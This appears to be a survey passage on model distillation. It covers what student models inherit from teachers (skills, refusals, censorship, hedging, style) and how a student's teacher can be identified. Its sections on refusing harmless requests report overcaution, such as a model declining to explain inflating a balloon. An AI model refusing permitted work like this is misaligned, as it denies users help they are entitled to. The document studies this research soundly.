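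| Test | Student before, % | Student after, % | Teacher, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on the same six sites | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 |
| Basic tasks on the business platform | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Longer tasks on the business platform | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 |

The student closed about half the gap with its teacher on the familiar sites, two fifths on the new platform's basic tasks and one fifth on its longer ones. It had learnt something general about using websites, but much less about long tasks. Lù and Reddy found that including the teacher's reasoning in the training data again produced a measurable gain.

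Working habits are the subject of Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, which compares ten coding agents on repairs to real software. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on trajectories by another of the ten, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale counted how often each agent used each kind of action and compared the resulting distributions, *p<sub>a</sub>* and *p<sub>b</sub>*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

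$$\text{JSD} = H(m) - \frac{H(p_a) + H(p_b)}{2}$$

Here *m* is the average of the two distributions, and *H* is entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is. The divergence is 0 if the two agents use each action as often as each other and 1 if they have no action in common. It was 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student, the lowest of any pair. Models from the same family but different generations averaged 0.518.

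The student used the teacher's whole range of actions and shared its most distinctive habit, creating a file and immediately running a test. That sequence made up 2.9% of the teacher's transitions between actions and 2.3% of the student's, and it was not the most distinctive habit of any other agent. However, the student's choice of actions was less varied than the teacher's, and the student was one of the two easiest agents for a classifier to identify.

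The study gives little reason to think that these habits made the student more capable. The student shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns in runs that solved the problem and 19.3% in runs that failed. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could improve success rates, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak support, especially since the successful runs may have been on easier problems.

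The evidence that the student inherited the habits is stronger but incomplete. Teacher and student worked within the same software framework, which shapes what an agent does, and the study did not include the Qwen model before fine-tuning. Some of the resemblance may therefore predate the fine-tuning.

### What a rival can extract through an API

Most of the reasoning students described above learnt from open models, but competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic have to buy text through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. The millions of exchanges reported in 2026 raise the question of how much ability competitors can gain this way.

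The s1 model and the web agent each gained a measurable skill from a closed Google model, using a few thousand examples or fewer. The s1 model came within one AIME problem of its teacher. But neither experiment tried to reproduce everything the teacher could do, and the web agent fell furthest behind on the longest tasks, which are closest to the work that companies now sell frontier models to do.

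How much a student gains also depends on access to the teacher's reasoning. Google's API returned the reasoning that s1 needed, whereas OpenAI keeps its models' reasoning private. The experiment with deleted steps suggests that a student could lose most of the benefit if it saw only polished solutions. This would explain why the campaign that OpenAI reported in September 2026 targeted the private reasoning, and why some of the requests to Claude asked for the steps behind a finished answer.

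Even a teacher's complete reasoning might not be enough for a student to match the frontier. Lambert thinks that teacher text contributes a shrinking share of the leading open models' performance, and DeepSeek's results with R1 are consistent with this. Distillation beat reinforcement learning for its 32-billion-parameter model, but the company still concluded that further advances may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distilling R1 into smaller models was also cheap only because DeepSeek had already paid to train it.

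These experiments did not measure how much a large laboratory gains from extraction. Such a laboratory has its own strong base models, can collect far more text than an academic group, and can continue training with reinforcement learning. Even a modest head start could help it considerably.

### Base model, volume and targeted data

Models of different sizes have been trained on the same dataset, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the base model from that of the data. The 17,000 R1 examples that raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME were a public collection called Bespoke-Stratos-17k. In tests by Guha and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same collection scored 14.3%, no better than the 15.0% that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored without it.

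More data eventually made up for the smaller base. The 7-billion-parameter students trained on successive OpenThoughts datasets scored 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The team also improved its choice of questions and changed the teacher, so the gains did not come from data volume alone. The stronger base needed much less data. Muennighoff and colleagues' student scored 50.0% after 1,000 examples and 53.3% after all 59,000, a difference of one problem.

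The choice of examples mattered most when there were few of them. The s1 team's model scored only 36.7% when trained on a random 1,000 examples from the same collection. Every large gain also came from data that targeted the skill being tested, as in the Berkeley team's experiment on Natural Questions.

The best evidence for skill transfer comes from strong base models trained on targeted examples that show their reasoning, though a large volume of data can partly compensate for a weaker base. The broad imitation models of 2023 had weak bases and were trained on general conversations with mostly short explanations, so their failure to match ChatGPT does not show that imitation can never transfer capability. Factual knowledge is still harder to pass on, because the data must contain each new fact, whereas thousands of examples can demonstrate the same method.

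## Inherited refusals and safety behaviour

A student model needs far fewer examples to learn to refuse than to improve at mathematics. LIMA responded safely to most sensitive requests after training on 13 refusals, while the smallest of the reasoning experiments used 1,000 worked solutions. One reason is that a model can decline a request without knowing how to answer it. This also means a student can learn to refuse without learning which requests its teacher would refuse.

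### How a few refusals spread

ChatGPT declined some requests, and people posted those conversations on ShareGPT along with the rest. Fine-tuning a model on them teaches it to decline requests too, because it is trained to reproduce refusals just like any other answer. Models trained on data without refusals generally refuse less.

Chatbots word their refusals in nearly the same way each time, so a student model learns them as easily as it learns ChatGPT's habit of using numbered lists. Almost any model will complete a refusal once it has begun one, so training mainly has to teach the student model when to begin one.

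Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, measured how much the fixed wording contributes. DeepSeek's R1 answers many questions about Chinese politics with a stock patriotic statement, for instance that Taiwan has always belonged to China, and a few with a flat refusal. The researchers added a handful of these censored answers, all about Taiwan, to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture and then asked it 200 new questions about Taiwan:

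| Censored examples added | What they contained | New questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | R1's stock answers, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10 | R1's stock answers, one from each of ten subtopics | 84.5% |
| 10 | The same refusal sentence every time | 98.5% |
| 30 | R1's stock answers, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten examples are about 1% of the training data. Spreading them over more subtopics made almost no difference, but repeating one sentence had a larger effect than tripling the number of varied answers. Naseh and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise.

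As the number of censored examples about Taiwan rose, the student also censored more answers on ten other Chinese topics. R1 leaves its reasoning empty when it censors an answer, and the student began to copy this even on some biology, chemistry and physics questions where there was nothing to censor. Its abilities barely changed. With 30 censored examples it scored 81.2% on a mathematics test and 43.4% on GPQA, compared with 84.6% and 41.9% without any.

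### What Vicuna added to LLaMA

Comparing the first LLaMA with Vicuna helps isolate the effect of fine-tuning on refusals. LLaMA's pretraining data predates ChatGPT, so any refusal behaviour Vicuna inherited from ChatGPT must have come from the fine-tuning.

In 2024, researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter versions of both models 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a collection of requests that a chatbot should decline. They formatted each request as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, but left out the usual introduction describing Vicuna as helpful and polite, because those words alone might have led the base model to refuse. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

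LLaMA declined about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some were what the researchers called "incompetent refusals", in which the model claimed it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Vicuna's refusals were long and explained what was morally wrong with the request. The researchers also tested two other pairs of base and tuned models. Across all three pairs, the average refusal rate was 48% before tuning and 90% after, so Vicuna must have refused at least about 70% of requests, even if the other two tuned models refused everything.

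A base model refuses because it predicts what an assistant would write next, and the web is full of people saying that they can't help or don't know how. How often it refuses can depend heavily on how the prompt describes the assistant. In an informal check, Pythia-12B, another model with pretraining data from before ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers, and all of them when the prompt included Vicuna's usual introduction. But many of these refusals were also incompetent.

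Vicuna therefore inherited the form of its refusals from ChatGPT and came to refuse more often, but the tendency to decline was already in LLaMA. The fall in toxic output after training on ChatGPT's text probably also built on a tendency already in the base model.

The figure of one half is rough. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that counting stock phrases works only if a model uses them consistently, and base models don't. The count would have missed a reply that simply began "No". But LLaMA sometimes just repeated the instruction, and a model that claims not to understand a request may be weak rather than cautious. If many of LLaMA's refusals were of this kind, ChatGPT's contribution was larger than the change in frequency suggests, because it also supplied harm as a reason for refusing.

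### Refusals in later base models

The other two base models in the experiment, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. ChatGPT's answers had spread across the web by then, so both models probably learnt the style in pretraining.

There are at least two rival explanations. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the next generation, said that its pretraining data included instruction data and some text written by earlier Qwen models. If Alibaba did the same for Qwen1.5, the "base" model had already received some training as an assistant. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which removes examples of people going along with harmful requests and makes refusal the more likely continuation.

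Filtering could make a model refuse more often, but it could not by itself supply a chatbot's phrasing. Synthetic text and instruction data could do both. The experiment offers slight evidence for instruction data in Qwen's case. Qwen's base model easily handled the special markers that tuned models expect around each turn of a conversation, whereas Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. The explanations can also overlap, because a synthetic corpus may contain ChatGPT's wording if the model that generated it had learnt from ChatGPT.

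LLaMA and Pythia show that base models can refuse requests without having been trained on ChatGPT's text. How much that text adds to refusals in models trained on it is still unknown. To find out, a developer would have to pretrain the same model twice, once with the chatbot text removed.

The researchers also looked for the direction in each model's internal activity that is associated with refusal. In Qwen and Gemma, the direction from the tuned model also worked in the base model. Adding it raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88% and made them refuse harmless ones, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. The directions in LLaMA and Vicuna matched less well, and LLaMA's own direction often produced incompetent refusals. Du's finding that the refusal direction transfers poorly from base to tuned models agrees with the LLaMA result but not the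 other two. The difference might come from ChatGPT text in the newer models' pretraining data, but LLaMA is also older and less capable, and one model is not enough to separate the two causes.

### Refusing harmless requests

A student model that has learnt when to refuse from a few hundred examples may rely on the wrong cues and refuse safe requests because they sound dangerous, which is called over-refusal. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", the ordinary term for stopping a computer program. The standard test for over-refusal is XSTest, which has 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

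Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced much of it to the stock opening sentence. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples from the cleaned Alpaca data and 256 answers to harmful requests. Most of those 256 answers consisted of a refusal statement followed by a reason. The researchers moved or removed the statement, changing as little else as possible, and trained a fresh copy of each model on every version. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with AdvBench as the test of harmful requests:

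| Form of the 256 answers | Safe XSTest requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then the reason | 39% | 2% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 3% |
| Reason, then the refusal statement | 60% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on the first version apologised, said it could not provide information about anything that might cause harm, and recommended caution when handling balloons. The model trained on reasons alone explained how to inflate one.

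Kim and Kim describe a request as carrying two signals, its meaning and its surface wording. A stock refusal is the same whether the request concerns explosives or forged banknotes, so a student can predict it fairly well from alarming words such as "blow up". To predict the sentence "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the student has to use the request's meaning. The improvement came with slightly more compliance on a second set of harmful requests, where the model trained on reasons alone complied 6% of the time instead of 2%. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed between 53.3% and 54.1% for the three versions compared, so over-refusal is another disposition that can change a great deal with little change in capability.

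Chatbot refusals also usually consist of an apology followed by a reason. A model trained on imitation data therefore probably learns to refuse harmless requests too, even if the teacher model answers them correctly.

The size of the effect varies a lot between experiments. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained on one fixed refusal declined only 9.2% of XSTest's safe requests and 76% of the unsafe ones. Kim and Kim used a stricter judge, which also counted partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures. Refusals also made up a fifth of their training data, which may be a larger share than in ordinary chatbot conversations.

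According to *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, LlamaGuard-3, an automatic classifier of harmful content, is unsuitable for measuring refusals of harmless requests because it correctly labels the refusal as safe text but doesn't account for the request being harmless. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced two newer tests. XSB has 580 single requests and separates full from partial refusals. MS-XSB builds a scenario over several turns to test whether the model uses the earlier conversation to recognise that a request is harmless.

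### A company's test of inherited censorship

Political censorship is a convenient trait for studying inheritance, because a Chinese teacher model may refuse a question that an American base model answers freely. On 29 July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds specialised models for financial firms and other businesses, published its own study, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). The researchers used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and wanted to know whether the student would also become reluctant to discuss subjects that are sensitive in China.

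The student attempted financial problems, and the researchers inserted a hint wherever its reasoning went wrong. They then trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens of a corrected continuation. DeepSeek wrote the continuations for one version of the student, and GPT-OSS wrote them for another.

To measure censorship, the company wrote 152 pairs of questions. One question in each pair concerned China, and the other asked about a similar event elsewhere. Half of the pairs covered political subjects, such as Tiananmen and the Gwangju uprising in South Korea, or Taiwan and Kosovo. The other half covered economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at rural banks in Henan and the seizure of deposits in Cyprus. The matched questions made it possible to tell a model that avoids all grim subjects from one that avoids only those about China.

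Four models from different American companies scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. They ran DeepSeek from its published weights on their own machines so a provider's filters could not affect the answers.

The pair of questions about famines shows how the judges scored answers. Asked about the Great Leap Forward, DeepSeek blamed bad weather and mismanagement, gave no death toll and praised the government's later commitment to food security. Asked about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. The judges scored the first answer between 8 and 40 and the second between 72 and 90. The student model trained on DeepSeek's text cited collectivisation and inflated grain quotas as causes of the Chinese famine, and scored between 87 and 100. High scores mark open answers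 in these examples but censored ones in the main results, so the researchers evidently reversed the scale.

For the 76 political pairs, the results were:

| Model | Questions on China | Matched questions | Censorship gap | Pairs with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | 45.45 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untouched | 15.75 | 15.32 | 0.43 | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | 0.26 | 54% |
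| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 | 49% |

An inheritance ratio puts the outcome in one number. It divides the student's movement away from its starting point by the distance from that starting point to the teacher:

$$\frac{-1.39 - 0.43}{45.45 - 0.43} \approx -0.04$$

On this scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the student fully copied the teacher's censorship. The small negative value means the student moved slightly away from its teacher, but the shift was not statistically significant.

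Across all 152 pairs, the average gap was 32.02 for the teacher, 3.94 for the untouched model and 2.58 for the DeepSeek-taught student. These averages imply that on the economic pairs the gap was about 19 for the teacher and 7 for the untouched model. The economic questions matter most to a bank, but the teacher and the untouched model differed less on them, which left the student much less room to move towards its teacher. The company also tested the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, but fewer than half of its political pairs gave valid results, and there was no DeepSeek-taught version of it.

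The measurements look sound. CTGT's founder, writing as cgorlla in a *Show HN* post about the study on the forum Hacker News, said that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores. CTGT also released the questions, scoring instructions and code. The company has an interest in reassuring customers about distilled models, although Semafor reported that the distilled models it sells do not use Chinese models.

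The main weakness is that the training gave censorship little chance to pass. The data contained nothing sensitive about China, so several readers on Hacker News objected that the result was self-evident. One quoted the study's count of 176 training examples of the student's own attempts. If each had about 100 tokens, the student saw fewer than 20,000 tokens of corrections, compared with 150 million in the largest Berkeley run. The company replied that it had deliberately kept the subject out of the data to test whether a trait can pass through unrelated text. Experiments have produced that effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights, which these two did not. As cgorlla acknowledged, theory predicted the result. The company plans to repeat the test with a Qwen model as the student.

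In the same study, the student trained on DeepSeek's text did no better at financial reasoning than the one trained on its own corrected work. DeepSeek's text thus had little effect of its own even on the skill it was meant to teach, so it is unsurprising that it did not change the student's political answers.

Semafor, which had early access to the study, wrote that the findings undercut one of the US government's main worries about Chinese open models. That is true for a company that distils a narrow skill into an American model and checks that the data is free of politics. The findings offer little evidence about a student model trained on a broad sample of a Chinese chatbot's conversations, where ten censored answers in a thousand might be enough to pass on the censorship. The study also covered only one teacher-student pair and did not test ordinary safety refusals.

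### Censorship in the models distilled from R1

The six student models that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 of R1's answers are a larger test of the same question. DeepSeek had not promised to keep politics out of the training data. Naseh and colleagues gave the students 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored but that two OpenAI models and one Meta model had not treated as unsafe. The students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13%.

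Most of the few censored answers concerned Tiananmen, and the researchers think that some of R1's censored answers may have slipped into the training set. These cannot have made up much of the set, because in the researchers' own experiment a 1% share was enough to make a model censor its answers to 82% of new questions on the subject.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, got a very different result with the largest student, a 70-billion-parameter Llama. It refused to discuss whole groups of subjects that Llama-3.3-70B would, including Taiwan and Tibet, protests, human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic. It also refused some subjects unrelated to China, such as academic dishonesty. Rager and colleagues could not tell whether the developer had deliberately trained the model to refuse these subjects or the model had generalised the refusals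 from other data.

The two studies tested the same model in different ways. Rager and colleagues searched for subjects that it refuses, counting a subject if the model declined at least half of a few test requests about it. Naseh and colleagues counted censored answers to a fixed list of prompts. About 90% of the prompts came from Reddit and Twitter, and these tended to be long. A student model might refuse a bare request to explain Tiananmen but still respond to a rambling question that mentions it. Technical settings can also affect refusals. Rager and colleagues tested a version of the model that the company Perplexity had retrained to answer such questions, and found that storing its weights at lower precision brought back refusals on ten groups of subjects.

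In both studies, the student used R1's stock sentence, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." It is therefore hard to deny that the student inherited some of R1's refusals, though the studies differ on how often they appear. *R1dacted* is weak evidence for any stronger claim, although *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as showing that R1's censorship transfers to distilled models.

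R1's measured level of censorship depends on how censorship is defined. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the full model on 646 sensitive topics and got an error or an empty reply for only 12, but found substantial evidence that other answers left out sensitive content. By Naseh and colleagues' definition, which includes stock patriotic answers, R1 censored its answers to every question they asked in 66 of 96 categories. Only 2.7% of the censored answers in their main collection were outright refusals. A study that counts only refusals would therefore miss most of R1's censorship, and could also miss censorship inherited by models trained on its outputs.

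A slanted answer also does not show which model was the teacher. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A student model that does the same might have learnt it from an American chatbot or from the Chinese text in its own pretraining data.

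## Inherited tone, hedging and formatting

When a chatbot answers a request, it can show caution with a disclaimer or a hedge, which people often confuse. A disclaimer is a stock statement about the chatbot itself, such as "As an AI language model, I don't have opinions." A hedge expresses doubt about a particular claim, as when an answer says that a treatment may help or that historians disagree. Tone is separate from both, and ChatGPT's is authoritative, with defined terms, numbered points and a firm conclusion. A model can call itself just a language model and then give the wrong date for a battle without any sign of doubt.

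Hedging is the hardest of these traits for a student model to copy properly, because a hedge belongs where the writer is likely to be wrong, and a student is often wrong about different things than its teacher. Disclaimers and tone are easy to learn because they barely change from one answer to the next.

### Disclaimers

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (2023) gives a rough idea of how often ChatGPT called itself "an AI language model". About 9% of its answers to 8,895 questions about health claims showed signs of abstaining, with openings such as "As an AI language model, I cannot provide". The figure was 4% for GPT-4 and 2% for Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

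Health questions probably draw more of these openings than requests for an essay, so the rate in ShareGPT may have been much lower. But even at a rate of 1%, 700 of the 70,000 conversations Vicuna trained on would have contained one. In a smaller dataset, 1% was enough to pass on R1's stock answers about Taiwan, though those examples all concerned one subject.

Users soon noticed the phrase "as an AI model" in student models. In the Hugging Face discussion *sharegpt dataset*, winglian asked for a version trained on filtered conversations to reduce the number of such responses. WizardLM, another LLaMA model, was trained on 70,000 examples generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, Willison describes an "uncensored" version of WizardLM, whose developer removed the moralising answers from the examples and retrained the model.

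The phrase "As an AI language model" still turns up in synthetic data. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) had a model write messages from imaginary users, then filtered out those in which the model wrote as itself instead of as the user. The phrase is the first example in the filter's instructions, which also say to keep messages where a user complains about such disclaimers.

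In newer models, disclaimers are weak evidence of which chatbot's outputs a model was trained on. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers to mental health questions by 41 models. Only 11% of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was unqualified to give medical advice, but 91% of Qwen 3.5 Plus's answers did, and the rates showed no clear pattern by model family or generation. A developer can easily add or filter out one stock sentence, regardless of how often it appeared in the teacher model's outputs.

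Advice to see a professional was far more common, appearing in 85% of answers overall, 95% of those to patients and caregivers, and 66% of those to clinicians. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) also treats the two separately, counting "I am an AI" as a disclaimer but excluding suggestions to consult a doctor.

### Whether doubt tracks accuracy

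A hedge is useful if hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones. A student can copy its teacher's hedges exactly and still make them much less useful. Suppose both answer the same 100 questions and hedge on the same 20. These numbers are invented:

| | Hedged answers that are wrong | Plain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Student | 14 of 20 (70%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |

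The student's hedges still carry some information. But its unhedged answers sound the same as the teacher's, so a reader who has learnt to trust the teacher's unhedged answers would be badly misled by the student's.

The Berkeley imitation models fit this pattern because they had ChatGPT's tone but not its accuracy. However, the experiment did not test whether they hedged in the right places.

Even in the teacher models, warnings were an unreliable sign of error. The study of health claims examined 100 answers per model that supported a false claim. A generic warning to consult medical professionals appeared in 25% of ChatGPT's, 28% of GPT-4's and 32% of Bing Copilot's, so most of the errors came without one. Because these counts cover only wrong answers, they can't show whether answers with warnings are more likely to be wrong. InstructGPT rarely gave such warnings, and 78% of its answers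 clearly agreed with the false claim. Alpaca's teacher belonged to the InstructGPT line, so Alpaca's training data probably contained far fewer warnings than Vicuna's.

Gekhman and colleagues used "I don't know" answers to show that a model can learn to express doubt where it lacks knowledge. But they first tested what the model knew, whereas an imitation dataset is not tailored to what the student model knows.

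### How recognisable a chatbot's prose is

Tone and formatting are easier to measure because they appear throughout an answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify a chatbot from a single answer. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same UltraChat prompts. After training on 10,000 answers per chatbot, the classifier identified the source of 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

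To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They repeated the tests on four base models, which continued passages of web text:

| Version of the text | Five chatbots, % correct | Four base models, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 87.3 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 | 75.4 |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9 | 68.3 |
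| Letters shuffled instead | 39.1 | 38.9 |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 74.0 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 | 44.7 |

The models differ mostly in word choice, since shuffling the words lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about six further points. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The first token of an answer was enough to identify its source about half the time.

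Paraphrasing and translation replace most of those words, yet accuracy stayed above 90%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the answers also differs between chatbots. A paraphrase also keeps the choice of points, their order and roughly the same level of detail, and any of these could identify a chatbot.

Formatting marks alone were enough to identify the source of 73.1% of the chatbots' answers but only 38.5% of the base models' answers, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Formatting habits therefore come mostly from training after the base model. The models' answers also differ in more than formatting, since telling four open instruction-tuned models to write in plain text without lists lowered identification accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

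### Passing the style on through synthetic data

Sun and colleagues then tested whether a student's style comes from its base model or its training text. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT-generated UltraChat dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' outputs apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so training on the same text removed about four fifths of the classifier's advantage over chance.

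For the reverse test, the researchers kept the base model the same and changed the teacher. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma each answered UltraChat prompts, and the researchers trained one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on each set of answers. A classifier told the two students apart with 98.9% accuracy, almost as well as it told their teachers apart (99.9%).

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the fine-tuning text determines most of a student's recognisable style. The second test showed only that the students differed from each other, not that each resembled its teacher, because its classifier was trained on the students' own answers. But only their training text differed, so the teachers' styles are by far the most likely explanation.

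The researchers also tried to infer relationships between finished models. They added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic data, to the five chatbots. For each of the six models, they trained a classifier on the other five and recorded which of those five it matched the excluded model's answers to. The classifier matched most of Phi-4's answers to ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

This is weak evidence that Phi-4 inherited traits from its teachers, as other results from the same test show. The classifier assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4, even though GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT tested, came out before Phi-4. It also assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and tended to assign Claude's and Gemini's to ChatGPT too. The classifier had to pick one of five models, so its choice shows which was most similar, but not whether the model that wrote the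 answers was trained on the outputs of any of the five.

### Family trees from overused words

Sam Paech, who runs a creative writing benchmark, compares models by the words they overuse. His *Slop Forensics Toolkit* has each model write to a standard set of prompts and builds a profile from the words and phrases that model repeats. It then arranges the models in a tree, either by joining the most similar profiles or by parsimony, a method from biology. Parsimony treats each overused phrase as an inherited trait and looks for the tree that requires the fewest gains and losses.

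In the best-known result, DeepSeek's earlier models sat near OpenAI's in the tree, while the updated R1 of May 2025 sat near Google's Gemini models (Breunig, 2025, *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry*). This suggested that DeepSeek had probably switched to Gemini for its synthetic data.

A sudden move between branches is more informative than a single resemblance, because a gradual build-up of ChatGPT text on the web would not easily cause it. A tree is still a poor way to show how open models descend from others, since a developer can mix text from several chatbots in one dataset. Breunig also notes that models from different companies now share habits that used to be distinctive, such as naming a character in a fantasy story "Elara".

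### Identifying a student's teacher

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such inferences in *Who's Behind the Text?*, using students whose teachers were already known. They trained separate add-ons for one language model to predict text by GPT, Claude or Gemini. They then attributed each new text to the family whose add-on improved prediction most, after allowing for how well that add-on predicted unrelated models' text. For each of the six public student models tested, this method picked the right family for between 63.3% and 93.6% of texts. Two students of GPT both resembled it, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Because the add-ons had learnt only from the teacher families' text, this result supplies the link missing from Sun and colleagues' experiment.

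Grammar alone can be enough. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "a careful answer" and "the final step" both became determiner, adjective, noun. They counted runs of three to five such labels and averaged the counts into a profile for each possible teacher. For a student *S* and a possible teacher *T*, the score over *N* prompts is

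$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)\right]$$

Here *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the distance between the student's answer to prompt *i* and the teacher's profile. *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from that profile, and *σ* is the spread of those distances. Subtracting *μ<sub>i</sub>* corrects for chatbots whose writing is similar to that of all the others. The candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher.

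The researchers applied this method to twelve models that other developers had made by further training two of DeepSeek's R1 students. Ten of the twelve were trained without any new text from R1. On each of four sets of prompts, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, but not of the two Qwen models from which the students had started. R1's grammar had therefore survived later training that rewarded results rather than resemblance to R1.

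A different approach looks at what changed during training. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measured how much better a student predicts a teacher's text than an earlier version of the same model does:

$$f(T) = \ell_R(y_T) - \ell_S(y_T)$$

where *ℓ* is the average loss per token on the teacher's text *y<sub>T</sub>*, *S* is the student and *R* is the earlier version. Among 19 students trained for the purpose, the method always found the right teacher out of four. Simply counting shared word sequences worked for students of Llama but identified none of those taught by GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate trial with a small Qwen model, 32 training examples were enough for the method to identify each of three teachers.

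This approach needs token probabilities and a suitable earlier version, and a closed teacher may not supply the necessary text. When the researchers used R1's final answers without its reasoning, accuracy on R1's students fell from 100% to zero.

Rawat and colleagues also found signs of an inherited habit in the use of individual characters. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusual characters outside the basic English set more often than other models do. Replacing these characters in o1's answers with plain codes made the answers harder to predict for four student models trained on o1's text. The effect was at least 50% larger than in any of the comparison models. Because the test used only 100 prompts, the researchers consider the result only suggestive.

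### Resemblance without a known teacher

Using the same methods on recent commercial models, Ko and colleagues found that Kimi-K2.6 resembled Claude in 85.2% of its texts, GLM 5.2 in 84.7% and MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo in 93.8%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro resembled GPT in 90.6%. The results are suggestive, but Ko and colleagues do not assume that any of these models learnt from Claude or GPT. Their method could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it could not recognise a style as belonging to Kimi's developer, Moonshot.

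In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 77% of Kimi K2.6's texts to its actual maker, Moonshot. The three strongest of the five detectors named Claude at least 89% of the time for both GLM-5.3 and K2.6's successor, Kimi K3. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

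A detector that doesn't recognise a new model may attribute its text to a famous laboratory by default. Desai and colleagues checked for this by reading the detectors' explanations, and concluded that it explained most of the cases in which an open model's text was attributed to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors found the same dry wit in their texts as in Claude's, and individual detectors found Claude's spaced dashes and habit of ending a piece where it began. These traits were much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical comparison of style showed the same shifts, even after the researchers removed features common to recent models generally.

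This is good evidence that Kimi K3's prose became more like Claude's, but weaker evidence of why. Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot makes it plausible that Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers. A developer could also cause such a shift by rewarding answers that Claude graded highly, or by using a public dataset that already contained Claude's text.

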